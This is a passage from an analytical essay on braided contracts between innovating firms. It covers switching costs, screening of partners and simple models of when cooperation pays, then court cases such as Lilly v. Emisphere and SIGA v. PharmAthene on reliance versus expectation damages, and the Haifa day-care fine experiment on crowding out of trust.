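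The project's novelty matters as much as the quality of the review. If the project is so novel that each firm misreads the other 20 percent of the time, a review that still catches four errors in five leaves only a 38 percent chance of avoiding an uncorrected misreading. The firms would then also need to forgive some apparent cheating.

Assuming that misreadings are independent is probably too optimistic, because a firm that has misread its partner once will be more suspicious at the next meeting. The calculation also leaves out the opposite mistake, in which reviewers accept a cheat's excuse. A committee that dismissed every complaint as a misunderstanding would identify every misreading, but it would also excuse all the cheating.

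### Deadlock, hold-up and distant executives

The mechanism can fail even when two firms understand each other perfectly, because they may still want different things. If their senior executives also disagree, nobody has a casting vote. Gilson and colleagues note that unanimity is common in these contracts but not essential, so the drafters could prevent some deadlocks by giving one firm the final say on certain questions. But that firm would not have to persuade its partner on those questions, so the partner would learn less from how it behaves in committee.

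A veto also makes hold-up easy. Suppose a stalled quarter costs a small firm $3 million and its larger partner $300,000. The larger firm could block a decision and offer to withdraw its objection for $1 million, and the small firm would save money by paying. Sharing data can correct a mistaken suspicion, but it doesn't remove a partner's bargaining power. The data might convince the small firm's scientists that the objection is a pretext, but the firm would still have to pay or wait.

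That power can also shift between the firms during a project. SCI became more exposed as Apple's purchase commitment ran out, while Apple came to depend on a manufacturing process that contained more and more of SCI's know-how. Gilson and colleagues observe that either company might at some point have threatened to stop cooperating unless it got a larger share. They expect bargaining to produce efficient decisions only if both sides are equally well informed and neither is strongly tempted to hold out. The mechanism helps keep both sides informed, but the temptation to hold out depends largely on what a firm would lose if the relationship ended.

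Executives may also understand the dispute less well than the people who started it. A chief executive who has to decide whether a toxicity test was reliable will probably ask the company's own chemists, who have already taken a side. Each executive may then become more certain that the other firm is acting in bad faith. Executives are better placed to settle disputes about money, staff or priorities, where they know things that the scientists do not.

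Executives' impatience with referrals can also do harm. A chemist who knows about it may keep quiet about a serious doubt, or agree to a compromise experiment that neither side believes in. The committee's minutes would then record a unanimous decision, and the executives would have no reason to look into it.

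## How shared knowledge makes cheating costly

Even without a misunderstanding, a firm may want to exploit its partner, for example by quietly using the partner's data elsewhere. Gilson and colleagues argue that exchanging information also gives a firm more to lose by doing this, because if it drives its partner away, it must find another and learn about it from scratch.

A switching cost is what a party must spend to replace its partner with one it knows to be equally able and reliable. For a buyer of standard goods in a market with many sellers, this cost is close to zero. It would have been much higher for Apple if it had tried to replace SCI after two years of joint work. The companies had designed the computers and the manufacturing process together around what SCI could do, so a new manufacturer would have needed time to adapt. Apple could have learned how good the new manufacturer's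 engineers were, and how the company behaved in a dispute, only by working with it. Apple could have moved the work to one of its existing suppliers, but each remaining supplier would then have had more leverage, and Apple would have had fewer partners to develop ideas with.

Apple's knowledge of SCI, such as how SCI's engineers respond to a failed prototype, was of little use with any other firm. It was therefore an investment in the relationship, much like specialised tooling. Usually only the firm that paid for tooling stands to lose if the two part, but in a braided contract both do, because both have invested in learning about each other.

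In braided contracts, both firms deliberately create switching costs, which grow as the firms learn. Economists often treat such costs as an unfortunate friction, or as something a seller imposes on its customers. When Deere and Stanadyne redesigned engine parts together, for example, the difference between the original part and the current one roughly measured how much a new partner would have to learn. Switching costs also rise when an industry starts changing faster, because a firm falls behind its rivals while it trains a new partner.

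Gilson and colleagues count damage to reputation as a switching cost, but a weak one in joint projects, because outsiders rarely learn why a project failed. They infer the importance of switching costs from the contracts' terms rather than from an estimate of what replacing SCI would have cost Apple.

### Screening out opportunists

The same reports and meetings also help a firm learn what kind of partner it has before it depends on that partner. This process, called screening, helps the firm avoid selfish partners, so it doesn't have to rely only on switching costs to restrain them.

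In the experiments mentioned earlier, about as many subjects acted selfishly as returned fair treatment. A firm cannot tell from a signature which kind of partner it has found, because an opportunist will also sign a promise that no court can enforce. But the early months of a project offer many small chances to cooperate or not, such as whether to volunteer a disappointing result. Each firm can watch how the other behaves while it has invested little and can leave without losing much. Warner-Lambert and Ligand had 15 months to do this, Apple and SCI had three years, and Deere and Stanadyne potentially had much longer.

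Gilson and colleagues add that the process itself deters opportunists. It takes a lot of time and effort, and an honest firm gets more in return than an opportunist does because it can use its reputation for cooperation with later partners. This argument is less convincing than the one about watching a partner's behaviour, because it depends on other companies learning how the firm behaved, which Gilson and colleagues think is difficult.

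Some evidence from other settings fits the idea that trust grows with experience. Gilson and colleagues cite research by John McMillan and Christopher Woodruff on businesses in countries with weak courts. After two years of dealing with a customer, firms offered on average 14 percentage points more trade credit than at the start. It is unclear from this figure whether sellers had weeded out bad customers or whether the remaining customers had more to lose by defaulting.

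A patient opportunist can also pass the test. Suppose half of all potential partners are opportunists, and a year of joint work exposes 70 percent of them but also drives away one honest firm in ten. A quarter of the remaining partners will be opportunists. If the year exposes only 40 percent of them, that share rises to two fifths. Gilson and colleagues accept that some firms will behave well until the stakes are higher, so they also rely on switching costs. They cite research suggesting that people's willingness to cooperate is fairly stable, but a company can replace its project team or be sold to a new owner. Its partner may then know much less about the company than the partner thinks.

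### When cooperation pays

A simple model shows how switching costs can sustain a relationship. The model and its numbers are illustrative and do not come from the contracts. Suppose a firm can gain b once by cheating. Its partner then leaves, and in the next period the firm pays K to replace it. The firm earns w per period in the original relationship and u per period outside it. The discount factor d is what one dollar in the next period is worth today. It is lower if the firm is impatient or thinks the relationship may soon end anyway.

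By cheating, the firm gives up w − u in every later period and also has to pay K. It therefore does better to cooperate if

b ≤ d[(w − u)/(1 − d) + K].

Suppose w is 10, u is 9, d is 0.9 and cheating would bring in 15. Without a switching cost, the right side is 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is less than 15, so the firm cheats. With a switching cost K of 10, the right side rises to 0.9 × 20 = 18, and the firm cooperates. The smallest switching cost that prevents cheating is about 6.7.

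The restraint can disappear even if neither firm changes its attitude. If other opportunities improve and u rises from 9 to 9.5, the right side falls to 13.5, and cheating becomes profitable again despite the switching cost of 10. In *Why Hold-Ups Occur*, Klein (1996) argues that each relationship has a "self-enforcing range" and that hold-ups occur when changes in market conditions push the relationship outside it.

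Klein also argued that businesses use courts and private sanctions together. Each party has only a limited amount to lose from a broken relationship, so written terms control some behaviour directly, or shift that potential loss between the parties to suit the market conditions they expect. This is close to the idea of braiding, but Gilson and colleagues add that written terms can also increase what each party has to lose, by requiring both to learn about each other.

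Economists disagree about how often hold-up happens. Klein used General Motors and Fisher Body as a leading example, but Ronald Coase later argued that General Motors bought Fisher to work more closely with the Fisher brothers on managing suppliers, and that there may have been no hold-up to escape. Coase also pointed to A.O. Smith, which supplied a large share of General Motors' car frames for decades and remained independent. Gilson and colleagues are sympathetic to Coase's account. If he is right, relationships may last under a wider range of conditions than the Fisher example suggests, although the length of the A.O. Smith partnership does not show why it lasted.

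*Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2002) gives a fuller model. A buyer promises a supplier a bonus for good work. Both can see how good the work is, but neither can prove it in court. The promise holds only if their combined temptation to break it is no greater than the present value of what the relationship earns them beyond their best alternative. With K at zero, the earlier condition has the same form for a single firm.

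This means a better alternative can end a relationship that is still worth more than the alternative. Suppose the relationship earns the two parties 12 a year, the alternative earns them 11, and the interest rate is 10 percent. The difference is worth 10 today, which outweighs a combined temptation of 8 to break the promise. If the alternative improves to 11.5, the difference is worth only 5, so the promise fails and the parties earn 11.5 a year instead of 12. Baker and colleagues derived this result for a supplier employed by the buyer, with the open market as the fallback, but their condition for independent firms subtracts the best alternative in the same way.

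Ownership also affects the temptation to cheat. If the buyer already owns the product, breaking a promise to pay 18 for it saves the full 18. If the supplier owns it, the buyer still has to bargain for it. Suppose the product is worth 20 to the buyer and 10 to anyone else, and the two sides agree on the midpoint, 15. Breaking the promise then saves the buyer only 3. Baker and colleagues note that the "asset" in their model could simply be legal title to the product. Ligand's right to compounds that Warner-Lambert dropped works similarly, because Warner-Lambert could not abandon the deal and keep the compound.

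The model leaves out the cost of replacing a partner and the role of formal contracts, both of which matter to a braided contract. After a broken promise, the buyer and supplier in the model keep trading with each other on ordinary market terms, so neither pays to find a replacement. Baker and colleagues acknowledged that leaving out formal contracts ignored how formal and informal terms might affect each other. In a later essay on their work, Gibbons, Baker and Murphy described a working paper on how formal contracts between firms might help the firms adapt informally as events unfold. That paper is much closer to the theory of braiding.

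### Gradual build-up or early lock-in

Firms could also make leaving expensive from the first day. In a Japanese keiretsu, a group of companies that own shares in one another, the partners commit to a long relationship and then work out how to share information. Some German banks built similar networks by buying stakes in related companies and lending to them long-term. A company that cannot leave does best by making the relationship work. In the calculation above, K would be 10 from the start, so even the first period would be safe.

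Gilson and colleagues accept that this arrangement has worked well elsewhere, especially where companies improve existing products step by step. They think it is poorly suited to more radical innovation, because a company may need partners from distant fields and cannot predict which ones. Early lock-in also removes much of the benefit of screening, since a firm that finds it chose badly can no longer leave cheaply.

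Gilson and colleagues' evidence includes Toyota's relationship with Denso, its main supplier of electrical and electronic components, which it spun off in 1949. By the late 1980s Toyota had decided it needed its own electronics expertise to monitor Denso better. It also began developing equipment with Texas Instruments and other suppliers. They interpret this as a move away from lock-in and towards open, closely monitored collaboration.

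They also cite a doctoral study of Taiwanese companies that made computer components for American and Japanese customers. The suppliers preferred the American habit of building a relationship by solving problems together, because it improved their skills faster. One chief executive thought that suppliers would become complacent if their customers could not leave, and compared suppliers protected in this way to "flowers in a greenhouse".

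The American evidence concerns a 1980s joint venture between a manufacturer and a computer services company to develop management systems. A lawyer who helped design it called it a "haven for shirkers". Employees who wanted to avoid work transferred to the venture, expecting nobody to notice in a new organisation with vague job descriptions. Managers at both parent companies also used it to get rid of colleagues who kept pressing new ideas on them. Similar experiences apparently helped persuade lawyers to let trust build gradually instead of starting with long commitments.

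This evidence is weak support for a general rule. The joint-venture story comes from an interview with one lawyer, and Gilson and colleagues call the American evidence anecdotal. They knew of no research directly comparing the two approaches, and they admit that German or Japanese managers might have behaved differently in the same venture. Vague jobs and unwanted staff could have ruined a short project too, so the long commitment may not have been to blame. The strain on keiretsu ties also had other causes, including new sources of capital, low share prices and pressure to use cheaper suppliers.

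The contrast is also less sharp than it looks, because suppliers in these systems usually went through long scrutiny before they became permanent partners, so they too built up some trust before the lock-in. At most, this evidence supports being wary of a long commitment to a partner the firm has not yet tested.

### When knowledge stops protecting a partner

Some of what a firm learns from its partner makes the partner easier to replace. A chemist who visits the partner's laboratory can learn how good its scientists are, which is hard to learn about scientists elsewhere, but can also learn how to do their work. If the firm learns enough to do the work itself, it doesn't need a new partner, so its switching cost may fall to almost nothing at the point when it knows its partner best.

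Eli Lilly appears to have reached this point with Emisphere, whose chemical carriers were meant to let patients take protein drugs by mouth. The two began joint research in 1997. According to the court that later heard their dispute, Lilly decided after several years that it no longer needed Emisphere and began secret research of its own. Boston Scientific, which sold stents made by its partner Medinol, had a licence to run a backup production line but also secretly set up manufacturing outside that licence. Close collaboration did not deter cheating in either case. But both examples come from lawsuits, which leave out firms that decided not to cheat, so they reveal little about how often switching costs succeed.

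Learning electronics made Toyota a better judge of Denso's work, as Gilson and colleagues emphasise, but also less dependent on Denso. The theory therefore depends on the duties that limit how a firm may use its partner's information, because without them the required reports could help a firm prepare to leave the partnership.

#### Unequal dependence

Gilson and colleagues write that the two firms' investments in knowledge are symmetrical, so neither can hold up the other at any point. But they also describe Apple and SCI as vulnerable at different times. A large company with many projects will also often lose less than a small one if they separate. Suppose the numbers are the same as in the calculation above, except that the small firm's switching cost is 10 and the large firm's is 5. The small firm will cooperate, but the large firm will cheat because its gain of 15 exceeds the right side,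 which is 13.5 in its case.

One possible remedy in Baker and colleagues' model is a fixed payment that moves some of the gains to the party with the stronger temptation. If the small firm pays the large one 0.2 per period, the large firm's right side rises to 15.3 and the small firm's falls from 18 to 16.2. Both now do better by cooperating. But the small firm is then paying its partner to be honest, which may look much like the hold-up that the contract was supposed to prevent. If the large firm's switching cost is only 1, no such payment can make cooperation the better choice for both firms.

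The calculation assumed that a firm leaves when its partner cheats, but high switching costs on both sides make leaving expensive for the victim too. With no switching cost, a firm whose alternative pays 9 per period will leave once petty cheating pushes its earnings below 9. If leaving costs it 10, it will stay as long as it earns more than 8. Its partner can therefore take up to 2 per period, instead of 1, without losing it.

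Gilson and colleagues recognise that two firms in this position may be tempted to bluff, each threatening to leave to get a larger share. They rely on the dispute procedure and early exit rights to reduce this danger. Those rights are most useful before the firms depend on each other. Later, a firm may be legally free to leave but unable to afford it.

#### The unprotected start

At first, neither firm knows much about the other, so K is close to zero. In the example, the relationship can then withstand a temptation of only 9. The firms can start by sharing information worth less than 9 to a cheat, then share more as they learn about each other. If each quarter of joint work adds 2 to the switching cost, they can safely share something worth 15 to a cheat after a year. McMillan and Woodruff describe a similar pattern among trading partners, who keep the potential loss small in early deals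 and let it grow with experience.

Some projects don't allow such a cautious start. Emisphere, for example, could not collaborate on its carriers without giving Lilly access to them. When a firm must reveal its most valuable information early, it has not yet tested its partner, and switching costs are still too low to protect it. Gilson and colleagues accept that at this stage the firm must rely largely on duties that a court can enforce.

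## What courts enforce and what damages they award

Gilson and colleagues want courts to use only low-powered enforcement when a firm relies on the law to protect information it had to reveal early. This kind of enforcement punishes a partner for provably breaking its promise to collaborate. High-powered enforcement would apply the ordinary remedies for breach of contract to a promised result, such as a working drug.

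Gilson and colleagues define low-powered and high-powered enforcement by the duty that the court enforces, not by the size of the penalty. A ruling that strips a company of a valuable licence for misusing its partner's data is low-powered, since any company can refrain from misusing data. Even a modest award for failing to find a drug would be high-powered, since no company can guarantee a discovery.

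Gilson and colleagues do not use this definition consistently. They write that a firm that breaks its promise to collaborate should owe only reliance damages, which repay what the injured party spent because it trusted the agreement. Expectation damages put the injured party where full performance would have put it. They call these high-powered even when the defendant only broke a duty to share information, probably because the sum depends on what the project would have earned, which the defendant never promised. A ruling that is low-powered in what it punishes can therefore still be high-powered in how it sets damages.

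### Lilly's secret research

In February 1997, Emisphere and Eli Lilly began searching for carriers that would let patients swallow protein drugs, starting with parathyroid hormone, an osteoporosis treatment that patients had to inject. Emisphere's knowledge reached Lilly quickly, as Judge David Hamilton recounted in *Eli Lilly and Co. v. Emisphere Technologies, Inc.* (2006). At a meeting in early March, Emisphere's scientists identified their best candidates and provided test results, including studies in primates. By early May, Lilly's chemists had made several carriers themselves, with critical help from Emisphere. In April 1998, Lilly paid $4 million to take up an exclusive licence.

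The licence covered only the agreed field of research. The first research agreement did not restrict who inside Lilly could see what Emisphere had shared. According to *Eli Lilly & Co. v. Emisphere Techs., Inc* (Dailey, 2007), a commentary on the case, the contracts came to include such limits, and they gave Emisphere ownership of any inventions from the collaboration.

Emisphere claimed that in 2000 Lilly secretly began testing the carriers with other proteins, and that staff from the joint project passed confidential information to the secret team. The evidence surfaced in September 2003 in Lilly's published application for a patent on a carrier compound for delivering GLP-1, a gut protein used against diabetes and obesity. Emisphere complained within weeks, and Lilly asked a federal court in Indiana to rule on the dispute. In August 2004 Emisphere ended the contracts.

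Gilson and colleagues describe three rulings that were open to the court:

- It could treat the agreement as no more than a patent licence and leave Emisphere to sue for infringement.
- It could hold that Lilly had promised a successful carrier and owed damages for not producing one.
- It could enforce only the ban on misusing information that Emisphere had shared.

Judge Hamilton found that Lilly had implicitly promised not to use Emisphere's information outside the licensed field, and held that Lilly's breach entitled Emisphere to end the contracts.

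Emisphere was complaining about misuse, so damages for a failed search were very unlikely. The court had to decide whether contract law added any protection beyond patent law. Gilson and colleagues think Emisphere would probably have had no remedy without contract law, because Lilly had infringed no patent. Emisphere later pursued an infringement claim, but the companies settled before a court decided it. Even a successful patent claim might not have covered everything Emisphere's scientists had taught Lilly's.

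### How heavy a low-powered sanction can be

Lilly lost a licence that had cost it $4 million, along with its investment in several years of joint work. *Tiny Biotech Wins Permanent Injunction Against Eli Lilly* (Fredenburgh, 2006) reported that in April 2006 the court added a permanent injunction over the patent application. Dailey writes that the court ordered Lilly to assign its interest in those inventions to Emisphere. Emisphere's chief executive, Michael Goldberg, told BioWorld after the 2006 ruling that the judge had "opened a golden door" to "massive damages". In September 2007 Lilly paid $18 million, as much as Emisphere's entire research budget for 2006, to settle the remaining claims.

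The low-powered label still fits what the court punished, because Lilly could have reported one failed experiment after another without owing Emisphere anything. A heavy penalty for misuse gives nobody a reason to hide bad results from the joint project, but it may discourage some legitimate research. Suppose a Lilly chemist who knows the carriers has an idea about a different protein. The more Lilly stands to lose, the more strictly it will tell its staff to avoid work near the boundary of the licensed field, and the judge had to infer part of that boundary from the contract.

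The case also shows why informal enforcement may need a court's help. Emisphere punished Lilly by leaving, an informal sanction. But Lilly held an exclusive licence, so leaving achieved little until a judge confirmed that the licence had ended. Emisphere could then work on the same hormone with another large drug company, Novartis.

The court did not decide whether damages should be limited to reliance. The 2005 trial was only about whether Emisphere could end the contracts, and the two sides settled while still gathering evidence on damages.

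### Medinol and Intel

Gilson and colleagues find a similar ruling in *Medinol v. Boston Scientific* (2004). Boston Scientific had secretly made stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open. No clause expressly forbade this, but a federal court in New York inferred a ban from the companies' close collaboration. It held Boston Scientific liable and left only the damages for trial.

The court also treated the secrecy as evidence of bad faith. A company that believes its contract allows a second factory has little reason to hide it. Concealment therefore makes this kind of cheating easier to prove once the partner discovers it, but it also takes the partner longer to find out. Lilly's research went on for about three years before the patent application revealed it.

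Gilson and colleagues' third example is a complaint that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, brought against Intel in 1998 on behalf of three customers. Computer makers could not design their next machines without knowing how Intel's next processors would perform, so Intel gave them specifications, samples and technical help in advance. The commission alleged that Intel had cut the three customers off, or threatened to, because of patent disputes. Digital had sued Intel for infringement, Intergraph had refused to license its processor technology to Intel for free, and Compaq had sued another computer maker over parts that Intel supplied. Digital and Compaq ended up exchanging licences with Intel, while Intergraph obtained a court order that kept the information coming.

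Intel settled in 1999 under a consent order that barred it from withholding advance information or processors to gain an advantage in an intellectual property dispute. Intel could still withhold them for other lawful business reasons. It did not have to supply companies that made competing processors, and it could give some customers more or earlier information as part of a joint venture. The order covered only the information Intel routinely gave customers so that they could use its processors, and excluded anything that would help a rival design one.

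Gilson and colleagues see the same principle here as in the Lilly case, because the regulator stopped Intel from abusing an exchange of information without forcing it into new partnerships. The comparison is loose, since the order came from a competition regulator rather than a court enforcing a contract, and it settled allegations that nobody had proved at trial. The order also restricted Intel's freedom to stop cooperating, an informal sanction that Intel could use to extract its customers' technology because they depended on it heavily.

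### Agreements to negotiate

Firms often start spending money together before they have a final contract. They may sign a letter that settles a few terms and commits them to work out the rest. American courts traditionally refused to enforce such "agreements to agree" because too much was missing. In 1987, in a case between an insurer and the Tribune Company, Judge Pierre Leval proposed that parties could bind themselves to negotiate the open terms in good faith without binding themselves to reach a deal. Lawyers call this a Type II preliminary agreement. In a Type I agreement, the parties have settled everything and only the formal document is missing. By 2007 courts in at least 13 states had followed Leval's approach.

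*Precontractual Liability and Preliminary Agreements* (2007), by Alan Schwartz and Robert Scott, considers the purpose of such an agreement. Scott is also one of the three scholars who developed the theory of braiding. As Gilson and colleagues present the paper's argument, two firms promise to invest at the same time to find out whether a project is worthwhile, but each is tempted to wait. If the partner's work shows that the project is hopeless, the firm that waited has saved its money. If the project looks good, the firm that waited can demand better terms from its partner, whose money is already spent. Fear of this may keep both firms from ever discovering a profitable project.

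Schwartz and Scott would make the firm that waited to invest repay what its partner spent. Each firm has in effect bought an option on the final deal, and the price is its share of the early investment. A court should make the firm pay that price but not force it to complete the deal.

For example, the watchmaker Swatch gave a retailer, Matterhorn, exclusive rights to seek franchises at 30 possible sites. Matterhorn investigated locations, and Swatch was to process its applications diligently. Swatch took four months over an application for a shop in Vail and then rejected it for improper reasons. In 2002 a New York bankruptcy court awarded Matterhorn what it had spent investigating the sites, but not lost profits, because nobody could be sure that the shop would have opened.

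Gilson and colleagues also approve of a ruling in which the injured party recovered nothing. A doctor named Kandel moved from New York to join a urology practice in Tennessee, which promised that after a year it would negotiate selling him shares. They negotiated but disagreed about how to value the shares, and the practice ended his employment. The courts found no bad faith. Gilson and colleagues argue that Kandel had accepted the risk that the talks would fail, and that he would have deserved to recover his costs only if the practice had cheated earlier, for example by refusing to invest in training him.

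They criticise *Tan v. Allwaste* (1997), in which a federal court in Illinois considered a letter of intent to buy a company called Geotrack. Under the letter, there was no deal until the parties signed a formal agreement, but they had to pursue one in good faith. While inspecting Geotrack, the buyer, Allwaste, learned that Geotrack had not been handing over payroll taxes. Allwaste withdrew, and refused to return to the deal even when Geotrack offered a lower price. Geotrack's shareholders had evidence that Allwaste withdrew because it had decided to stop buying companies. The court held that a jury could find this to be bad faith, and it did not limit the possible damages to Geotrack's costs.

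According to Gilson and colleagues, Allwaste had done the inspection it promised and should have been free to leave for any reason. If a change of strategy can be a breach, a letter of intent becomes close to a commitment to buy. They go further and argue that parties to a braided contract need not bargain at all after making their promised investments. Courts could easily apply this rule, but it would give the words "negotiate in good faith" almost no effect. Those words were in the companies' letter and may be part of the reason Geotrack agreed not to use Allwaste's offer to attract other buyers.

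Judges also disagreed about how much to award. In *Venture Associates v. Zenith* (1996), Judge Richard Posner reasoned that if the parties would have signed a contract but for one side's bad faith, the victim could, at least in theory, recover the lost profit, because the bad faith caused the loss. He added that the amount might be impossible to prove when the parties had not agreed on the terms. Judge Richard Cudahy, who wrote separately, would have allowed only reliance damages, because the threat of a larger award could push people into agreements they did not want.

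Even a lawful exit can be expensive under a regime that Gilson and colleagues call low-powered. Hexion agreed to buy the chemical maker Huntsman for $10.6 billion and to use its "reasonable best efforts" to arrange financing. If it failed, it would owe at most $325 million, unless it had deliberately breached the contract. When the economy worsened, Hexion obtained an opinion that the combined company would be insolvent and sent it to its banks. In 2008 a Delaware court held that Hexion had deliberately broken its promise by failing even to raise the problem with Huntsman. The court ordered Hexion to keep its financing promises but refused to force it to complete the purchase. Hexion's side eventually paid $750 million in cash to settle.

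### How the measure of damages changes behaviour

An invented example shows why the choice between the two measures matters. Suppose a large firm and a small one each spend $2 million exploring a project with a one-in-five chance of success. Success would be worth $20 million to the small firm. The large firm has many other opportunities and expects a net gain of only $500,000 from joining, before counting any legal liability.

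The large firm worries about a mistaken judgment. Suppose there is a 4 percent chance that the project succeeds, the large firm then withdraws because its plans have changed, and a court mistakes this for bad faith. Under reliance damages, the large firm would owe the small firm's $2 million, an average cost of $80,000, so it still joins. Under expectation damages, it would owe $20 million, an average cost of $800,000, which is more than it hoped to gain, so it stays out.

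The small firm worries that the large one will deliberately shut it out of a success. If that never happens, the small firm expects to gain 0.2 × $20 million − $2 million, or $2 million. Under reliance damages, a small firm that is shut out gets back only the $2 million it spent, so it should not join if it expects to be shut out of more than about 56 percent of successes. Under expectation damages, it would receive the full $20 million whether the large firm kept its word or a court made it pay, so it can join even with a partner it distrusts. This assumes that courts always catch real cheating and that lawsuits are free, which makes expectation damages look better than they are.

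The measure of damages also affects what people are willing to say. Suppose a manager at the large firm writes to the joint committee that the project may no longer suit the firm's plans. The warning would save the firm $100,000 in wasted work but raise the chance of a mistaken judgment from 4 to 5 percent. That extra risk costs $20,000 on average under reliance damages and $200,000 under expectation damages, so the warning is worth sending only under reliance damages. Gilson and colleagues fear that such caution would weaken trust, and the next section examines the experiments behind that fear.

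### SIGA and the $113 million award

Delaware's highest court chose expectation damages in a dispute over a smallpox drug called ST-246. In late 2005 the drug's owner, SIGA, was running out of money and needed about $16 million to finish developing it. SIGA turned to another company, PharmAthene, and by January 2006 they had worked out a detailed term sheet for a licence, with the words "Non Binding Terms" on every page. The plan resembled a braided contract in some ways, since it included a joint research committee and research that PharmAthene would fund under an agreed plan and budget.

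The companies decided to try a merger instead. In March PharmAthene lent SIGA $3 million to keep the work going. If the merger failed, the loan agreement required both companies to negotiate a licence in good faith "in accordance with" the term sheet. The June merger agreement repeated this obligation.

ST-246 soon looked much more valuable. It passed its first human safety trial, and SIGA won government funding that included $16.5 million from the National Institutes of Health. In October, after the merger deadline had passed, SIGA's board ended the merger agreement. In November, SIGA sent PharmAthene a 102-page draft agreement. In *Siga Tech. v. PharmAthene* (2013), the Delaware Supreme Court described how much the terms had changed.

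| Payment to SIGA | Term sheet, January 2006 | SIGA's draft, November 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence fee or upfront payment | $6 million | $100 million |
| Milestone payments | $10 million | $235 million |
| Royalties on sales | 8 to 12 percent | 18 to 28 percent |
| Share of further profit | Half of any margin above 20 percent on sales to the US government | Half of all remaining profit |

SIGA also wanted the right to settle disputes on its own. When PharmAthene insisted on the term sheet, SIGA's lawyer replied that the parties had nothing more to discuss unless PharmAthene dropped that condition. PharmAthene sued in December 2006.

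The trial judge found that SIGA had acted in bad faith and that the companies would otherwise have agreed on a licence. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that expectation damages are available when a judge makes both findings about a Type II agreement. It defined bad faith as conscious wrongdoing with a dishonest purpose, so negotiating foolishly or stubbornly is not enough.

The trial judge then had to value an unsigned licence for a drug that had not yet been sold. He asked what the companies could reasonably have expected in December 2006, starting from a forecast by PharmAthene's expert. He removed sales to foreign governments and later replacement orders, for which he found too little evidence, and cut expected sales to the American military by about half. He arrived at damages of $113 million. With interest, SIGA (2015), by then in bankruptcy, put the total at about $195 million. PharmAthene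 (2015) counted more interest and some costs, and put it at about $205 million.

The same judge had decided in 2011 that any such figure would be too speculative. He changed his mind partly because the Supreme Court had clarified the law, and partly because SIGA had since won a large government contract for the drug. Justice Seitz upheld the award in *SIGA Technologies, Inc. v. PharmAthene, Inc* (2015). The injured party must show with reasonable certainty that it lost some profit, but the amount can be an estimate. If the breach caused the uncertainty, a court may resolve doubts against the party responsible. SIGA's bad faith, for instance, was why no licence had ever set the research costs.

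*Negotiation in Good Faith* (2016), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, concluded that Delaware courts could now award expectation damages even when the amount was not "reasonably certain". One justice dissented and, as the law firm Morris James noted in *Supreme Court Upholds Expectation Damages Award For Breach of A Preliminary Agreement*, pointed out that other jurisdictions had allowed only reliance damages in such cases.

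#### What the award means for the theory

Gilson and colleagues wrote in 2010 that expectation damages for breach of a braided contract would be speculative, because the breaching firm leaves before the parties have agreed on the final project. They could reply that SIGA's promise was not really part of a braided contract. The companies had already agreed on a fee, milestones and royalties, which resemble the commercial terms that Pharmacopeia and Bristol-Myers Squibb fixed in advance. The theory allows strong enforcement of such terms. By contrast, the seller in Posner's Zenith case had not agreed on a price and was free to ask for more as the business became more valuable.

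That reply is reasonable, but the case also shows a weakness in the argument for reliance damages. Gilson and colleagues reason that courts can leave the final decision to the parties, because rational parties will pursue a good project and drop a bad one. But SIGA refused the licence because the project had become so good that it no longer wanted to share it. Internal estimates on SIGA's side valued the drug at $3 billion to $5.6 billion, so repaying PharmAthene's expenses would have cost little compared with the value of keeping the whole drug. Switching costs offered little protection either, because SIGA had new funding and no longer needed a partner.

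There is also some evidence that the promise encouraged PharmAthene to take part. The trial judge accepted testimony that it would not have lent the $3 million without assurance that it could expect to control the drug, through a merger or a licence on the agreed terms. The small firm in the example is in a similar position.

Both companies also had reason to regret their candour once they were in court. When the first grant arrived, SIGA's finance chief wrote to its chief scientist that it was "a damn shame we had to merge". The courts cited that email as evidence of seller's remorse, and PharmAthene relied on SIGA's own valuations in arguing for damages. PharmAthene had told SIGA it would consider splitting the profits equally. In 2011 the trial judge used that offer to work out what the companies would have agreed, and gave PharmAthene a remedy significantly less favourable than the term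 sheet. The Supreme Court later put more weight on the original terms. A careful lawyer who read these opinions would advise clients to write less down and offer fewer compromises, which would hinder people trying to solve a technical problem together.

The ruling probably threatens early research less than later negotiations. In a 2012 case, the Delaware Supreme Court had allowed only reliance damages because the deal would have failed anyway. Firms that have barely begun an uncertain project can seldom prove what contract they would have signed, let alone what it would have earned. The risk grows as the results improve and the firms write down commercial terms.

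Drafters can also choose which state's law applies. New York's highest court had held that a party who breaks an agreement to negotiate owes only reliance damages, although a federal appeals court doubted that this limit applied in every case. SIGA's loan and merger agreements named the laws of different states, and SIGA argued that the loan agreement should govern. The court in SIGA's case applied Delaware law, as the merger agreement specified, because that agreement was later and covered more of the relationship. The governing-law clause may therefore have determined whether SIGA owed PharmAthene $113 million or only its expenses.

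## Whether legal sanctions weaken trust

The choice between reliance and expectation damages would matter much less if any legal sanction damaged trust. A braided contract leaves the outcome to informal enforcement, so each firm has to believe that the other wants the project to work. If a court can punish a firm for withholding reports, the firm may send the reports that the contract lists and treat everything else as optional. Its partner then can't tell whether the firm wants the project to work or only fears a lawsuit, and may start doing the minimum too.

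Legal sanctions may weaken trust, a problem known as crowding out. Gilson and colleagues surveyed the experiments in 2010 and found much evidence that legal sanctions displace trust and much less that the two reinforce each other.

### Fines for late parents

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports the best-known evidence, from a 20-week study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to wait with the children whose parents came late. The parents' contract mentioned no penalty for lateness. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres began charging parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child if they were ten or more minutes late.

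Late arrivals roughly doubled at the six centres, from an average of 8 a week each before the fine to about 16 while it was in force. In the four weeks after the centres dropped the fine, the average was about 19. The four centres that never charged a fine averaged between 8 and 10 throughout.

Gilson and colleagues take this to mean that parents stopped seeing punctuality as an obligation to the community and started seeing lateness as a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also offered a different explanation. Before the fine, parents did not know what would happen if they were late too often, and a manager might have excluded their child. The fine gave them reason to believe that it was the worst they would face. This would explain why lateness rose gradually, as parents tested the centres' reactions, and why it stayed high after the fine ended.

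If a fine weakens people's sense of obligation, almost any sanction in a braided contract could do harm. But if parents simply learned that lateness was cheap, the harm came from announcing a small, fixed penalty. In that case, a contract that charged $10,000 for each late report might lead to more late reports. Pharmacopeia and Bristol-Myers Squibb could end their agreement over a serious, uncorrected breach, but that right didn't put a fixed price on a breach.

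### Penalties for low effort

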